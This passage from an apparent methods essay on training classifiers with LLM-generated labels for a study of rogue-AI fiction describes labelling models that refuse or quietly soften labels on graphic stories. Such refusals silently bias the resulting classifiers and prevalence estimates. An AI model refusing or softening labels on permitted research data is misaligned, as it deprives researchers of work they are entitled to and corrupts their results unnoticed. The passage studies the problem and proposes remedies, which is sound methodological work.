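But NarraBERT's ratings concerned qualities like sense of place and characters' thoughts, which give a large model little reason to refuse or soften its answers. Labels for killing and deception may already be wrong when the classifier learns from them. If the large model refuses the most graphic passages and the researcher drops them, the classifier never sees that kind of story in training and has to guess at its label. If the parser instead stores the refusals as "none", the classifier learns to treat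 graphic violence as a sign of a harmless story. It will then apply that rule to millions of passages, and the log will contain no refusals to alert the researcher.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, explain why a larger training set doesn't solve this. They split the classifier's error into two parts:

total error ≈ (gap between the truth and the large model's labels) + (gap between those labels and the classifier)

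Having the large model label more training passages shrinks the second part but leaves the first unchanged, because the classifier is learning to imitate that model.

They tested this by training RoBERTa on human labels, and then on labels from two small Qwen2.5 models. For film reviews, the source of the labels made almost no difference. For tweets containing hate speech or offensive language, a score that gives every class equal weight fell from 0.75 out of 1 with human labels to 0.65 with labels from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.57 with labels from the 7-billion one. The errors were concentrated in the rarer classes, and rogue-AI stories are likely to be a rare class in any web corpus.

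The classifiers also became less consistent with each other. When the researchers trained five on the human labels for the tweets, all five gave the same answer 88.5% of the time. With labels from the smaller Qwen, all five agreed only 47.4% of the time. Researchers who train only one classifier can't detect this inconsistency.

Lu and Smith brought the score back to 0.74 by prompting the larger Qwen for each label several times with different worked examples, and substituting a human label whenever the answers changed. This method is good at finding uncertain labels, but it would miss a softened label that the model gives every time, which is the main worry with dark fiction. Hand-labelling some of the refused stories and adding them to the training set would help fill the gap left by refusals, as long as the researcher keeps other refused stories for testing.

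Rare categories also need a different sampling plan for training data. NarraBERT needed pairs of events to learn how events relate, but only 35% of passages contained two. Johnson and colleagues therefore drew a separate set of event-rich passages, which yielded 61,000 pairs instead of 24,000 for the same labelling cost. A project on rogue-AI fiction could similarly use a blocklist to find likely stories for training, while still drawing its gold sample at random.

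A classifier trained only on human labels inherits no errors except the readers' own. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on discussions among software developers still clearly outperformed prompted language models at labelling such text. The best model prompted without examples labelled 85% of the comments correctly but scored only 0.50 out of 1 on the toxic ones. The disadvantage is the amount of reading. A few hundred gold labels are enough to check a labeller, but training a classifier usually takes many more, and most passages in a random sample would not be about AI.

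### Sending only the refused stories to a second model

The simplest fix is to keep the first model and send the stories it refuses to label to a more permissive one. This fills in the missing labels, but the two models may apply different standards, and the permissive model labels mostly the darkest stories.

Suppose that half of the mild stories in a corpus contain deception, and half of the graphic ones do too. One model would mark 40% of each group as deceptive, and a second would mark 60%. The first model labels all the mild stories but refuses half of the graphic ones, regardless of whether they contain deception, so the researcher uses the second model for those. The combined labels will show deception in 40% of mild stories and 50% of graphic ones. The researcher might conclude that graphic stories contain deception more often, when the only difference is which model labelled them.

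LALA shows that two models can mark the same answers differently even with identical instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3 14B marked the same 36,227 answers, using the same scoring guide and reference answers. They gave the same mark 66.5% of the time, including failed replies that automatically got zero from both. Qwen gave the higher mark to 24.7% of the answers and the lower mark to 8.8%. One question was about a joke in which a man in a bright shirt is asked where he got "this number", meaning a telephone number, and answers as if the question were about his shirt. A model explained the joke by referring to a vinyl record that the text never mentions, and Qwen gave this explanation full marks while Sol gave it none. If Sol had refused to mark the darkest answers and Qwen had marked them instead, their marks would probably have been too high.

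An overlap sample can reveal such a difference. The researcher has the second model label a random sample of the stories that the first model did label. Suppose the models agree on 240 of 300 stories. Of the other 60, 40 are labeled deceptive only by the second model and 20 only by the first. The second model then applies the deception label 6.7 percentage points more often, plus or minus about 5 points, which is enough to show that the two sets of labels shouldn't simply be pooled. The 80% agreement rate would not have revealed this, because it would be the same if the disagreements were evenly split.

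The overlap sample contains only stories that the first model labeled, so the two models could agree on those and still differ on the ones it refused. Retrying the refused stories can fill in some of the missing labels. In the Swiss study, most of the prompts that ever led to a refusal or disclaimer did so in only one or two of three attempts. If refusals of stories are as erratic, the first model will sometimes label a story on a retry, and the researcher can compare that label with the second model's. For stories that the first model always refuses, the researcher needs human readers to check the second model's accuracy.

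With gold labels from both groups, the researcher can correct each model's labels separately. In the earlier example of 10,000 stories, the first model labelled 8,500 and marked 2,385 of them as rogue-AI stories. Suppose a second model labels the 1,500 refused stories, with a false benign rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 20%. It marks 1,140 of them, which brings the total to 3,525, or 35.3% of all the stories. Correcting that total with the first model's error rates gives 43.2%. Correcting each model's labels with its own error rates gives 32.9% for the answered stories and 80% for the refused ones. Weighting these by the number of stories in each group gives the true figure of 40%.

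If the second model labels the refused stories well, it can probably label the others too. Using it for the whole corpus takes more computing time, but the same model then labels every story, so the graphic stories can be compared directly with the mild ones.
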